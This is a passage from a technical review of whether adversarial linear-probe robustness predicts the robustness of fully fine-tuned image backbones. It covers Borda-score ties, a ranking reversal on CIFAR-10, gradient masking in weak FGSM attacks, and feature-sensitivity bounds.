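### The Borda score and EfficientNet-B0

The agreement is weaker when the Guide's other score decides the ranking. The Borda score treats each pair of a dataset and a test condition as a voter v, which ranks all the configurations by accuracy:

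$$B(i) = \sum_{v} \big(m_v - \mathrm{rank}_v(i)\big).$$

Here m_v is the lowest rank that voter v gives. With 80 configurations and no ties, each voter's top-ranked configuration earns 79 points and its lowest-ranked earns none. With 30 voters, the maximum total is 2,370. The paper uses this score to compare configurations within one training method because it rewards consistent performance. To compare across methods, the paper uses the sum score. A configuration with an excellent result on one dataset and poor results elsewhere does relatively better by sum score.

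By Borda score, rho between LP-50 and FFT-50 is 0.57 for TRADES and 0.32 for Classic AT. EfficientNet-B0 accounts for part of the drop from the sum-score figures. Its two probes rank 9th and 10th of all 80 by Borda score, but the same configurations rank 78th and 80th after full fine-tuning. Within each loss's 40 configurations, EfficientNet-B0 ranks fifth after probing and last after fine-tuning. Without it, rho rises to 0.67 for TRADES and 0.40 for Classic AT.

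Linear probes on EfficientNet-B0 have a mean accuracy over the 30 tests of only 3.3 per cent with Classic AT and 1.8 per cent with TRADES. The TRADES figure is no better than random guessing.

The high rank most likely comes from the problem with scores near zero, because a probe that always gives the same answer beats every probe that has no accuracy left under attack. If 70 of the 80 probes had none left, the constant probe would earn about 70 points, while a truly robust probe with 50 per cent accuracy could earn at most 79.

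The published totals support this account. EfficientNet-B0's TRADES probe has 1,387 Borda points, and at most 948 of them can come from the 12 tests without an attack, so at least 439 come from attacked images. The true number is probably far higher, because a classifier at chance level should rank near the bottom on clean images.

Adding up the Borda scores of all 80 configurations shows how common the ties must be. Without ties, the total would be the same for every training method, but it is about 96,000 for FFT-50 and only about 56,000 for LP-50. Accuracies on clean images vary widely, so ties there cannot explain much of the difference, and most of it must come from the tests under attack. The difference would roughly fit a case where about 13 of the 80 probes kept some accuracy under a typical attack and the rest tied at zero.

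A probe does not get these points just by having low accuracy. MobileViT-small's probes have even lower sum scores than EfficientNet-B0's, 0.28 with TRADES and 0.32 with Classic AT, and rank 53rd and 51st by Borda score. Their accuracy falls well below chance, so the attacks still change their predictions. EfficientNet-B0's probes seem to have become almost insensitive to the image, as expected from the reasoning about the lowest possible loss for a head that cannot resist the attack.

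Eight of the ten best probes by Borda score use robustly pretrained backbones, and these eight probably have some robustness that the others lack. But the score exaggerates their lead in the same way. The robust ConvNeXt-base with TRADES is sixth by Borda score but 42nd by sum score, with a mean accuracy of only 11 per cent. The sum score is more sensible for comparing probes, so the lower Borda correlations should count for less than the sum-score correlations of 0.77 and 0.45. The Borda scores are more useful for learning about the probes' accuracy under attack.

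### Whether the probe predicts robustness or ordinary accuracy

The sum score avoids ties at zero, but it mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy. Of its 30 tests, six use clean images and six use corrupted ones, so a classifier with no resistance to adversarial attack could still score as much as 12. All 80 LP-50 configurations in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* score below 12, so the whole probe ranking could in principle reflect only performance on clean and corrupted images.

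Four of the five robustly pretrained backbones have higher Borda scores than clean and corrupted images alone could supply. DeiT-small's Classic AT probe has 1,889 points, about half of which must come from attacked images. The fifth, ViT-base, has only 578 points with Classic AT and 512 with TRADES, too few to show whether any came from attacked images. The ordinarily pretrained backbones may get nearly all their points from clean and corrupted images. The highest sum score among them is 8.1, for the TRADES probe of EVA02-base, a transformer pretrained without labels. Its 948 Borda points are exactly the maximum for the 12 tests without an attack. Apart from EfficientNet-B0, no probe on an ordinarily pretrained backbone has more than 967.

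Earlier results from Hua and colleagues suggest the same, since their adversarial probes on backbones with ordinary pretraining stayed below 5 per cent robust accuracy. If that limit held for all three attacks in the benchmark, the 18 attacked tests could add no more than 0.9 points to EVA02-base's score. The other 7.2 points would correspond to an average accuracy of 60 per cent on clean and corrupted images, which is unremarkable for a linear probe.

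After full fine-tuning, accuracy on attacked images contributes much more to the score. Thirty-five of the 80 FFT-50 configurations score above 12, so they must have some accuracy under attack. The best, a ConvNeXt-base pretrained on ImageNet-22k and fine-tuned with TRADES, scores 19.79. Even with perfect accuracy on the clean and corrupted images, it would have to average 43 per cent on the attacked ones to reach that score. The rho of 0.77 is therefore a correlation between a probe score that is mostly ordinary accuracy and a fine-tuned score that includes a good deal of robustness.

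The probe can still predict robustness indirectly if the backbones with the highest clean accuracy after fine-tuning are also the most robust. The Guide has evidence of this for FFT-50. Averaged over the six datasets, the mean absolute correlation between test conditions is 0.80. Clean accuracy correlates most strongly with accuracy on corrupted images and least strongly with accuracy under the l1 attack. A backbone that separates the classes well for a linear head may therefore also be a good starting point for adversarial fine-tuning.

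How far this indirect route can be trusted is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let x be the probe score, y ordinary accuracy after fine-tuning and z robust accuracy after fine-tuning. Any three correlations must satisfy

$$\rho_{xz} \ge \rho_{xy}\,\rho_{yz} - \sqrt{(1-\rho_{xy}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}.$$

Suppose the probe correlates with ordinary accuracy at 0.77 and ordinary accuracy correlates with robust accuracy at 0.80. These values are only illustrative, since the published figures don't separate the conditions in this way. The correlation between the probe and robust accuracy could then be anywhere from 0.616 − 0.383 = 0.23 to 0.616 + 0.383 = 1.00. Two strong correlations are therefore compatible with anything from weak to perfect agreement between the probe and the robustness a practitioner cares about.

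A direct test would rank the backbones by their accuracy under each attack, once after linear probing and once after full fine-tuning. The paper's tables give only the combined scores, but the separate measurements are in the project's online repository. The Borda totals suggest that the probes would make this comparison difficult. If most probes on ordinarily pretrained backbones have zero accuracy under attack, they can't be ranked against each other, and the result will depend on the few backbones that keep some accuracy.

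A probe trained on clean images might therefore predict FFT-50 just as well, but the benchmark has only adversarial probes and cannot test this. In a related result, Hua and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.896 between how well accuracy transfers under standard linear probing and how well robustness transfers under adversarial linear probing. Where standard linear probing did about as well as full fine-tuning on clean images, adversarial linear probing was more robust than adversarial full fine-tuning. Their explanation is that when the pretrained features suit the new task, the adversarial probe can use the robustness already in the backbone.

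The result shows that an adversarial probe can give much the same information as a standard one. The adversarial probe would add even less for a backbone with no robustness to preserve. The result concerns robustly pretrained models on different tasks, so it doesn't show that standard probes rank backbones correctly on one task.

### How reliable the fine-tuned ranking is

A correlation with FFT-50 is only as informative as the FFT-50 ranking, and *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, a later conference paper that Heuillet also co-wrote, gives a reason for caution about that ranking. It reports that adversarial fine-tuning of ordinarily pretrained backbones can perform poorly even when the permitted perturbations are small. On difficult tasks or with strong perturbations, the fine-tuned model may barely learn the task at all. The training attack slows the model's adaptation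 to the new task early on, and the model does not fully recover later. Varying the strength of the attack on a schedule during training prevented the problem in the paper's tests on six pretrained models and five datasets.

The earlier benchmark trains with a single perturbation size, 4/255, and 35 of its 40 backbones had ordinary pretraining. Some of its low FFT-50 scores may therefore reflect a failure of the training recipe. Such failures may also explain why some backbones score very differently under the two losses. CoaT-tiny scores 15.8 after fine-tuning with TRADES but 6.0 with Classic AT, and a ViT-base (a transformer) pretrained on both captions and labels drops from 15.2 to 5.8. Without repeated runs or the learning curves, we cannot tell whether such a drop comes from the loss, an unlucky hyperparameter search or a failure early in training.

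Such failures would not explain why the Classic AT probe does worse than the TRADES probe, since both are compared with the same fine-tuned rankings, but they could raise or lower both probes' correlations. Failures unrelated to backbone quality would add noise and hide some of the agreement. But a backbone whose features already separate the new classes has less to learn during the difficult early stage, and may fail less often. In that case, the probe would partly be predicting which backbones can be fine-tuned without failing when the attack strength is constant from the first epoch. A schedule that prevented failures in the other backbones could make the probe less accurate, even as it improved the fine-tuned models.

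## Evidence that fine-tuning reorders the backbones

Heuillet and his co-authors found that linear-probe and full fine-tuning robustness agree after adversarial adaptation. Linear probing is a less reliable guide after standard adaptation, where both methods train on clean images. The main evidence comes from *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, in which Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) attacked the same eight backbones after linear probing and after full fine-tuning. When the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each image, the two robustness rankings agree only weakly, and on CIFAR-10 they are partly reversed. The rankings agree fairly well when the attacker uses one perturbation for all images.

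### Eight backbones of one size

All eight backbones are ResNet-50 convolutional networks with 23.5 million weights, pretrained on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. None had robust pretraining. One had ordinary supervised pretraining, and the other seven were self-supervised, meaning they learned without labels. SimCLR and MoCoV3 train the network to give two altered views of an image similar features and different images dissimilar ones. BYOL and DINO train one branch of a network to match the output of another. SwAV sorts features into clusters, while Barlow Twins and VICReg keep features from duplicating one another.

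All eight backbones have the same architecture, so differences in size cannot create or hide a correlation, as they can in a pool of mixed architectures. For the same reason, the results may not extend to transformers or larger networks.

Çağatan and colleagues adapted each backbone to nine datasets, without adversarial training at any stage. They ran 18 per-image attacks and 16 universal ones. The per-image attacks included single-step FGSM, several versions of PGD, and attacks that change only a few pixels.

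### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single pattern δ that the attacker adds to every image. The attacker looks for a pattern of limited size that changes the classifier's prediction on most images:

$$f(x + \delta) \neq f(x) \quad \text{for most } x, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The earliest method goes through a set of images one at a time. For each image, it finds a small change that would push the image across a decision boundary, adds that change to the pattern, and projects the result back into the permitted range. Later methods can work without labels, and some work without images. Fast Feature Fool, for example, looks for a pattern that maximizes the activations inside the network. L4A targets the lowest layers because fine-tuning changes them least.

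A universal perturbation is not tailored to each image, so it usually does less damage. On ImageNet, the per-image attacks removed 54 to 64 per cent of each model's clean accuracy on average, while the universal attacks removed 36 to 50 per cent.

### What the published correlations compare

Çağatan and colleagues measure vulnerability by the relative drop in accuracy, which is the share of clean accuracy that the attacks remove. They report these Spearman correlations between the drops on ImageNet and the drops after transfer to the nine datasets:

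| Attacks | ImageNet and LP | ImageNet and FFT |
|---|---|---|
| Per-image | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Universal | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Neither column compares LP with FFT. The ImageNet classifiers of the seven self-supervised models are also linear heads on frozen features, so the LP column largely compares one linear probe with another on the same backbone. A high correlation there is unsurprising. Çağatan and colleagues conclude from this correlation that linear probing reliably measures a pretrained model's downstream robustness. That conclusion is reasonable for a practitioner who will keep the backbone frozen, but it does not cover fine-tuning.

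The published coefficients also do not determine the direct correlation between linear-probe (LP) and full fine-tuning (FFT) robustness. Among any three variables, two of the correlations limit the third. For per-image attacks, the published values of 0.79 and 0.12 allow an LP–FFT correlation anywhere from −0.51 to 0.70. For universal attacks, 0.83 and 0.88 narrow the range to between 0.47 and 1.00.

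The supplement gives each model's average accuracy over the nine datasets under both linear probing and fine-tuning, so the correlation between the two can be calculated directly. For relative drops in accuracy, rho is 0.17 under per-image attacks and 0.76 under universal attacks. For accuracy under attack, the values are 0.33 and 0.83. On either measure, probe results predict the ranking of fine-tuned models poorly under per-image attacks and fairly well under universal ones.

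Much of the disagreement under per-image attacks comes from the supervised backbone, which ranks last of eight after linear probing and third after full fine-tuning. Removing it, which leaves the seven self-supervised backbones, raises rho for accuracy from 0.33 to 0.61. A probe would therefore make self-supervised pretraining look more robust relative to supervised pretraining than it is after fine-tuning.

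### The reversal on CIFAR-10

The sharpest disagreement appears on CIFAR-10 under the weaker of two FGSM attacks. The table gives each backbone's accuracy under that attack.

| Backbone | After standard LP (%) | LP rank | After standard FFT (%) | FFT rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 42.84 | 1 | 62.3 | 8 |
| SimCLR | 37.86 | 2 | 67.3 | 5 |
| MoCoV3 | 33.04 | 3.5 | 72.0 | 3 |
| VICReg | 33.04 | 3.5 | 68.6 | 4 |
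| Barlow Twins | 32.95 | 5 | 66.9 | 7 |
| BYOL | 31.04 | 6 | 67.0 | 6 |
| DINO | 27.57 | 7 | 77.8 | 2 |
| SwAV | 19.38 | 8 | 79.9 | 1 |

SwAV moves from last in adversarial robustness under linear probing to first after full fine-tuning, while the supervised backbone drops from first to last. Choosing the backbone with the most robust linear probe would therefore produce the least robust of the eight fine-tuned models, 17.6 percentage points behind SwAV.

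Rho for this table is −0.63. The main text rounds the probe accuracies to one decimal place, which ties Barlow Twins with MoCoV3 and VICReg at 33.0 and changes rho to −0.73. Only nine of the 10,000 test images separate Barlow Twins from the other two. Because so few images can change rho by 0.1, it cannot support a precise claim, although both values are clearly negative.

For two unrelated rankings of eight models, rho is at least 0.74 in absolute value slightly less than 5 per cent of the time. The correlations in both versions fall just short of that threshold. The approximate 95 per cent interval around −0.63 runs from −0.93 to 0.15. Leaving out either SwAV or the supervised backbone changes rho to −0.45.

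On CIFAR-100, the same attack gives a rho of −0.26, so the linear-probing and fine-tuning rankings disagree but are not reversed. SwAV is again last after linear probing but rises to fourth after fine-tuning, where MoCoV3 leads. The supervised backbone drops from first to third.

### The other attacks and datasets

The CIFAR-10 result could be an accident of using a single weak attack, so the next table covers the wider set of attacks, using the average accuracies in the supplement. The last column gives the regret under per-image attacks from fine-tuning the backbone that did best under the same attacks after linear probing.

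| Dataset | Rho, per-image | Rho, universal | Regret, per-image (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.45 | 0.69 | 6.1 |
| Aircraft | −0.11 | 0.24 | 5.2 |
| Cars | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Food-101 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 9.4 |
| Flowers | 0.24 | 0.62 | 1.4 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.29 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| Caltech101 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.0 |
| Pets | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.0 |

Under per-image attacks, the correlation on CIFAR-10 is still negative, and SwAV moves from last after linear probing to first after fine-tuning. No other dataset shows a clear reversal. SwAV is last under both methods on Pets and falls from seventh to last on Caltech101, so its rise on CIFAR-10 does not show that fine-tuning generally favours it.

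The nine per-image correlations average 0.15, compared with 0.61 for universal perturbations, and the universal correlation is higher on every dataset except Pets. The nine results are not independent, since they come from the same eight backbones, but the pattern does not depend on one unusual dataset. The Food-101 figure is less certain than the others because the published Barlow Twins averages for that dataset are inconsistent. If the error is in the per-image average, rho would be about 0.45 instead of zero.

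The probe does better when judged by regret than by correlation. Its regret averages 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for a backbone chosen at random. Much of this is because MoCoV3 has the highest average across the nine datasets under both methods and both kinds of attack, and the probe often identifies it as a good choice even when misordering the rest. On CIFAR-100, however, the probe ranks VICReg first, which gives a regret of 9.4 points, compared with an expected 5.2 for a random choice.

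Çağatan and colleagues suggest that universal perturbations exploit weaknesses that pretraining builds deeply into a network, while fine-tuning can change the network's response to per-image attacks. The correlations and the design of attacks such as L4A, which target layers that fine-tuning changes little, both fit this explanation. But the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. A test could fine-tune only the upper layers and check whether the backbones keep their ranking under universal perturbations while their ranking under per-image attacks changes.

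### How weak the attacks are

The FGSM attack in the CIFAR-10 table has a size of 0.25, apparently in units of 1/255. That is a sixteenth of the l∞ budget in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. FGSM also takes only one step, so it can miss adversarial examples that an iterative attack would find.

A second FGSM attack, with four times the perturbation budget, shows that this does happen. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a perfect attacker would never do worse with it. Yet all seven self-supervised probes on CIFAR-10 are more accurate under the larger attack. SwAV's accuracy rises from 19.4 to 47.5 per cent, and SimCLR's from 37.9 to 59.9. The same happens on CIFAR-100. Only the supervised probe becomes less accurate, as expected.

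This is a warning sign of gradient masking, in which the gradient points the attacker in a poor direction even though adversarial examples exist nearby. With the same larger budget, 20-step PGD finds such examples, reducing all eight probes to at most 0.03 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. FGSM's single step seems to overshoot these examples.

The problem could also affect the ranking at the smaller budget. Replacing the single FGSM step with 20 PGD steps at that budget lowers SimCLR's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 37.9 to 23.5 per cent and its rank from second to sixth. SwAV stays last and the supervised backbone stays first, so the weak attack does not explain the two most striking positions in the probe ranking. It may explain some of the others, and it may also affect the fine-tuned ranking.

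The supplement is supposed to list the fine-tuning results for each attack separately, but its tables for Aircraft, Caltech101, Cars, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all repeat the per-image results for linear probing on Aircraft. The averages below these rows don't match them and differ between datasets, so they probably come from the correct data. We can therefore compare the averages, as above, but not the results under PGD alone.

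An average over 18 attacks is also a weaker test than a single strong attack. On the CIFAR-10 probes, one attack reduces every model to zero accuracy, so it cannot separate them. Another changes a single pixel and leaves every model above 81 per cent, so it mostly measures clean accuracy. With AutoAttack's worst-case scoring, nearly every probe would have a robust accuracy of zero, leaving no ranking to compare with full fine-tuning.

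The universal averages have a milder version of the same problem. Several universal perturbations leave the CIFAR-10 probes at almost exactly chance accuracy (10 per cent), so small differences there are weak evidence about robustness.

### Eight backbones or seven

The pool may contain fewer distinct networks than it appears to. Barlow Twins and VICReg have almost identical results after linear probing. On Flowers, both have a clean accuracy of 94.92 per cent and accuracies of 66.36 and 25.96 per cent under the two FGSM attacks. On Pets, all three figures also match. Separately trained networks would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the two checkpoints may hold the same or nearly the same weights. Çağatan and colleagues do not comment on the match.

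If the weights are the same, the two fine-tuned versions are effectively repeated runs, and the difference between them roughly indicates training noise. Their accuracies under the weaker FGSM attack on CIFAR-10 are 66.9 and 68.6 per cent. Four of the eight models, including these two, fall within that range, so their order could easily change in another run. SwAV and DINO lie about 10 points above the range, and the supervised backbone lies more than 4 points below it. The changes in rank of those three backbones are therefore more credible than the exact value of rho.

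### Whether the head or the backbone is responsible

Çağatan and colleagues also tried to locate the source of the vulnerability. Let f be a backbone's features for a clean image and l the head's class scores, with f_adv and l_adv the corresponding values after the weaker FGSM attack. They define a direction ratio and a magnitude ratio:

$$D = \frac{\text{mean}\,(1-\cos(l, l_{\text{adv}}))}{\text{mean}\,(1-\cos(f, f_{\text{adv}}))}, \qquad
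M = \frac{\text{mean}\,\|l-l_{\text{adv}}\|_2}{\text{mean}\,\|f-f_{\text{adv}}\|_2}.$$

D compares how far the attack rotates the class-score vector with how far it rotates the feature vector, and M compares the lengths of the two changes. A large D means that a small rotation of the features becomes a large rotation of the scores. This suggests that the head amplifies the disturbance, which is also the interpretation in the paper's discussion. But the caption of the table of ratios labels values above 1.5 "backbone dominant", which is hard to reconcile with the formulas.

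After linear probing on CIFAR-10, SwAV has a D of 3.1 and loses 79 per cent of its accuracy, while SimCLR has a D of 1.5 and loses 58 per cent. For linear probes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, regressions that predict this drop in accuracy from D and M have an R² of 0.56 to 0.85. After fine-tuning on the two CIFAR datasets, R² is only 0.05 to 0.52. SwAV and DINO still have two of the three highest values of D on CIFAR-10 (1.7 and 1.9), but now have the smallest drops.

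Çağatan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets the head give stable predictions even when the features change direction. Alternatively, fine-tuning may make the features move less. A ratio cannot distinguish these explanations, because it can stay the same while its numerator and denominator both shrink. The denominator of each ratio, the average movement of the features, would be more informative.

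The regressions are also less convincing than their R² values suggest. Two predictors fitted to eight unrelated points would give an average R² of 0.29 by chance, and the value has to exceed about 0.70 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. M has a further weakness. For a linear head with weights W, the change in the scores is

$$l_{\text{adv}} - l = W\,(f_{\text{adv}} - f).$$

Multiplying W and the head's constant terms by ten makes M ten times larger without changing any predictions. On ImageNet, M is 17.4 for SwAV and 3.0 for the supervised backbone, but part of this gap may come from the scale of SwAV's features and weights rather than greater vulnerability.

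### Robustness rises and falls during fine-tuning

The robustness of a fine-tuned backbone depends on when training stops, but the comparisons so far treat it as one number. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tracked robustness during standard adaptation of one transformer, a ViT-Base with ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-21k. They adapted it to five datasets by seven methods. These were linear probing, full fine-tuning and five that train only a small number of weights inside the network.

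They attacked the models with 15-step PGD at ε = 1/255. They repeated the attack every 50 steps during the first 700 training steps, because measuring once per epoch could miss rapid early changes. Later measurements were 1,000 and then 6,000 steps apart.

On Caltech256, full fine-tuning and three of the partial methods reached about 90 per cent clean accuracy within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25 per cent near step 400, then fell to about 10 per cent by the end of training, and it was still falling long after clean accuracy had made most of its gains. Li and colleagues found the same rise and decline across their methods, with the peak in the first three epochs.

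Their explanation is that the model first uses stable features from pretraining and later picks up features of the new dataset that help with clean images but are easy to attack. They support it with a simplified model of a two-class task, in which each image has one reliable feature and d weak ones. Each weak feature points towards the correct class with an average strength η. The pretrained classifier gives every weak feature a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of them. Li and colleagues derive that 99 per cent accuracy then requires

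$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}.$$

The formula wrongly implies that full fine-tuning (k = d) can reach the same accuracy with weaker features, which are easier for an attacker to overturn. Its derivation treats a feature's old and new contributions as independent, although both come from the same feature. When k = d in this model, fine-tuning doubles every weight, which changes no prediction, so the required strength remains 2.33/√d. The measured rise and fall does not depend on this model, but the explanation for it remains a hypothesis.

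The share of the network that a method trains also matters. Li and colleagues compared the best trade-offs between accuracy and robustness that each method reached during training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, BitFit, which trains only the constant terms in each layer, did best. On two harder datasets, Caltech256 and CUB-200 (bird species), Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules, did best, ahead of both linear probing and full fine-tuning.

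These experiments used only one backbone, so they cannot show whether rankings change during training, but they do show that robustness can change enough to reorder backbones. The fall of about 15 points on Caltech256 is larger than the 11-point range Çağatan and colleagues found among eight fine-tuned backbones on Caltech101 under per-image attacks, although the attacks and datasets differ. If some backbones peak sooner or decline faster than others, the probe ranking could match the fine-tuned ranking at step 400 but not at convergence. Testing this would require attacking several backbones at regular intervals during fine-tuning and correlating their robustness with the probe results each time.

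## What theory says about frozen and updated features

An attacker can change a linear probe's prediction only by changing the features that the frozen backbone computes from the image. Measurements on the pretrained backbone can therefore bound the damage an attack does to a probe, and *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves such a bound. Full fine-tuning updates the backbone, so the same measurements don't bound the damage to a fine-tuned model. A separate theory about how fine-tuning distorts pretrained features covers updated backbones, but it concerns unfamiliar images rather than attacks.

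### A bound on the loss of a linear head

Let g(x) be the features of an image x and W the matrix of the head's weights, with one row W_i for each class, so that the class scores are Wg(x). Let L be the expected loss on clean images, and L_adv the expected loss when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each image. For n images drawn independently, the theorem of Nern and colleagues gives, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

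$$L_{\text{adv}} \le L + C_1\, s(W)\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon} \|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2 + C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

- C₁ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the class scores. For cross-entropy it is 2, if the largest change in any one score counts as the change.
- s(W) is the size of the head's weights. For cross-entropy it is the length of the longest row of W.
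- The average over the n images measures how far an attacker with budget ε can move the features.
- C₂ is the largest value that the loss can take. With 10,000 images and ρ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.014 times C₂.

The proof for cross-entropy takes five steps.

1. An attack δ changes the score of class i by W_i · (g(x + δ) − g(x)).
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the length of W_i times the distance that the features move.
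3. The loss rises by at most twice the largest change in any score. The worst case is that the correct class loses that amount while the other classes gain it.
4. The attack that raises the loss most may not be the one that moves the features furthest. Using the furthest movement can only make the bound larger, so the bound still holds.
5. Averaging over the images gives the middle term. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from the true average, gives the last one.

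Hoeffding's inequality requires a classifier that does not depend on the sample, so the n images cannot be the ones that trained the head.

For example, a head with two classes and two features might have W₁ = (1, 0) and W₂ = (0, 1). An image of class 1 with features (3, 1) then has scores of 3 and 1 and a loss of 0.127. If an attacker can move the features a distance of 1 in any direction, the loss rises most when they move straight towards class 2, to (2.29, 1.71). The loss there is 0.443, an increase of 0.316, while the bound on the increase is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2.

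A second theorem in the same paper deals with predictions instead of losses. An image of class y keeps its label under every permitted attack if its features never move further than

$$\min_{j \ne y} \frac{f(x)_y - f(x)_j}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2},$$

where f(x)_j is the score of class j. In the example this distance is 2/√2 = 1.41, so an attack that moves the features by 1 cannot change the prediction.

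Both results are loose in practice. Nern and colleagues trained a probe for CIFAR-10 on a robustly pretrained backbone and measured a clean loss of 0.82, which rose by 0.74 under attack. The bound allows a rise of 2 × 4.4 × 0.98 = 8.6. A probe that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of only 2.30, so the bound does not guarantee that the attacked probe is better than guessing. Across their six combinations of backbone and dataset, the bound allowed 12 to 55 times the measured rise. The second theorem's condition held for 13 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, although 42 per cent withstood the attack.

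An upper bound also cannot rank backbones by itself. If one backbone has a bound of 6 and another has a bound of 8, the second may still lose less under attack.

### The adversarial sensitivity score

Nern and colleagues call the average feature movement in the bound the adversarial sensitivity (AS) score. A practitioner can calculate it from unlabelled images of the new task, without training a head. They estimated it with 20 steps of PGD, which may miss the largest movement.

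They tested the score on two robustly pretrained backbones, one trained on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene). The l∞ budget was 8/255 for the first backbone but only 1/255 for the second, because enlarging tiny images to ImageNet size produces blocks of identical pixels. The table shows the results of standard linear probing.

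| Pretraining data | New dataset | AS score | Rise in loss under attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 70.9 | 42.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.47 | 78.5 | 56.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.80 | 84.0 | 56.2 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.14 | 91.2 | 85.3 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 4.14 | 92.4 | 15.8 |
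| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 9.40 | 87.2 | 0.0 |

For the ImageNet backbone, the score separates the one task where robustness transferred from the two where most or all of it disappeared. It is less informative for the CIFAR-100 backbone, where the differences are small and CIFAR-10 has the lowest score but loses the most accuracy under attack.

Smaller differences did matter when the tasks were more alike. Nern and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise or zoom blur to CIFAR-100 and probed the CIFAR-100 backbone on each version. Under the strongest blur, the score rose from 0.84 to 1.20 and robust accuracy fell from 46.8 to 35.5 per cent. When the original dataset and its six corrupted versions were ranked by score, robust accuracy fell at every step but one.

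The AS score bounds the extra loss that an attack causes, but robust accuracy also depends on the probe's clean accuracy. When Nern and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 images fed to the ImageNet backbone from 256 to 128 pixels a side, robust accuracy rose from 16 to 57 per cent. At 64 pixels, the AS score fell further, from 12.7 to 8.2, but robust accuracy dropped to 48 per cent because clean accuracy fell from 86 to 64 per cent.

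These comparisons rank datasets for a fixed backbone. The score is less suited to choosing a backbone for a fixed dataset because it depends on the scale of the features, as does the magnitude ratio M of Çağatan and colleagues. Rescaling the features does not change the bound if the head's weights scale inversely, but those weights are unknown until someone trains the probe.

### What changes when the backbone changes

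The theorem holds for any features and any linear head, however they were trained, so it also applies to a fine-tuned model. But the bound then depends on the sensitivity of the fine-tuned features, which nobody can measure before fine-tuning. The pretrained backbone's score therefore bounds the loss of a linear probe, but not that of a fully fine-tuned model.

FFT can substantially raise or lower the sensitivity. Standard FFT on CIFAR-10 raised the CIFAR-100 backbone's score from 0.98 to 8.93. On Fashion-MNIST, it lowered the ImageNet backbone's score from 53.2 to 9.0.

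A simple inequality shows what a prediction about FFT would need. If g is the pretrained backbone and g′ the fine-tuned one, then for every attack δ

$$\|g'(x+\delta)-g'(x)\| \le \|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\| + \|g'(x+\delta)-g(x+\delta)\| + \|g'(x)-g(x)\|.$$

The first term on the right is the movement that the AS score measures. The other two are how far fine-tuning shifts the features of the attacked image and the clean image. If both shifts are small, the fine-tuned features cannot be much more sensitive than the pretrained ones, and a probe should predict the fine-tuned model's robustness fairly well. If either shift is large, the pretrained score is of little use for predicting it.

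Nern and colleagues compared the robust accuracy of linear probing (LP), full fine-tuning (FFT) and LP-FT, which first trains a linear probe and then fine-tunes the whole network starting from that probe. They trained all the models on clean images.

| Pretraining data and attack size | New dataset | LP (%) | FFT (%) | LP-FT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 42.2 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
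| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 56.2 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 56.8 | 7.5 | 27.1 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 38.4 | 44.5 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 | 63.5 | 73.9 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 85.3 | 85.8 | 85.9 |

Full fine-tuning (FFT) had higher clean accuracy than linear probing (LP) in all six cases. Its robust accuracy was far below LP's for the CIFAR-100 backbone and equal or better for the ImageNet backbone. Nern and colleagues found no correlation between LP and FFT performance. For the robust accuracies in the table, rho is 0.14.

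That figure is weak evidence about how backbones rank, because it mixes two backbones, three datasets and two attack sizes. The ranking of the two backbones reverses between LP and FFT on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-100 backbone leads after LP even though it was tested with the larger attack, but the ImageNet backbone may lead after FFT only because its attack was eight times smaller. A fair test would use the same attack on both.

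The results for LP-FT are also hard to interpret. LP-FT beat FFT in four of the six cases, but it had only half as many epochs of full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that robustness declines late in standard fine-tuning, so the shorter fine-tuning could account for some of the gain.

### Why a random head distorts good features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed LP-FT to address a different problem. They wanted to explain why fine-tuned models often do worse than probes on images unlike the training set, such as photographs when the training images were sketches.

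Their theory uses a model simple enough to analyse, in which a matrix B turns the input x into features and a head v turns the features into a number, vᵀBx. The rows of the matrix X are the training inputs, and Y holds the correct answers. For squared loss, the gradient with respect to the backbone is

$$\nabla_B = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

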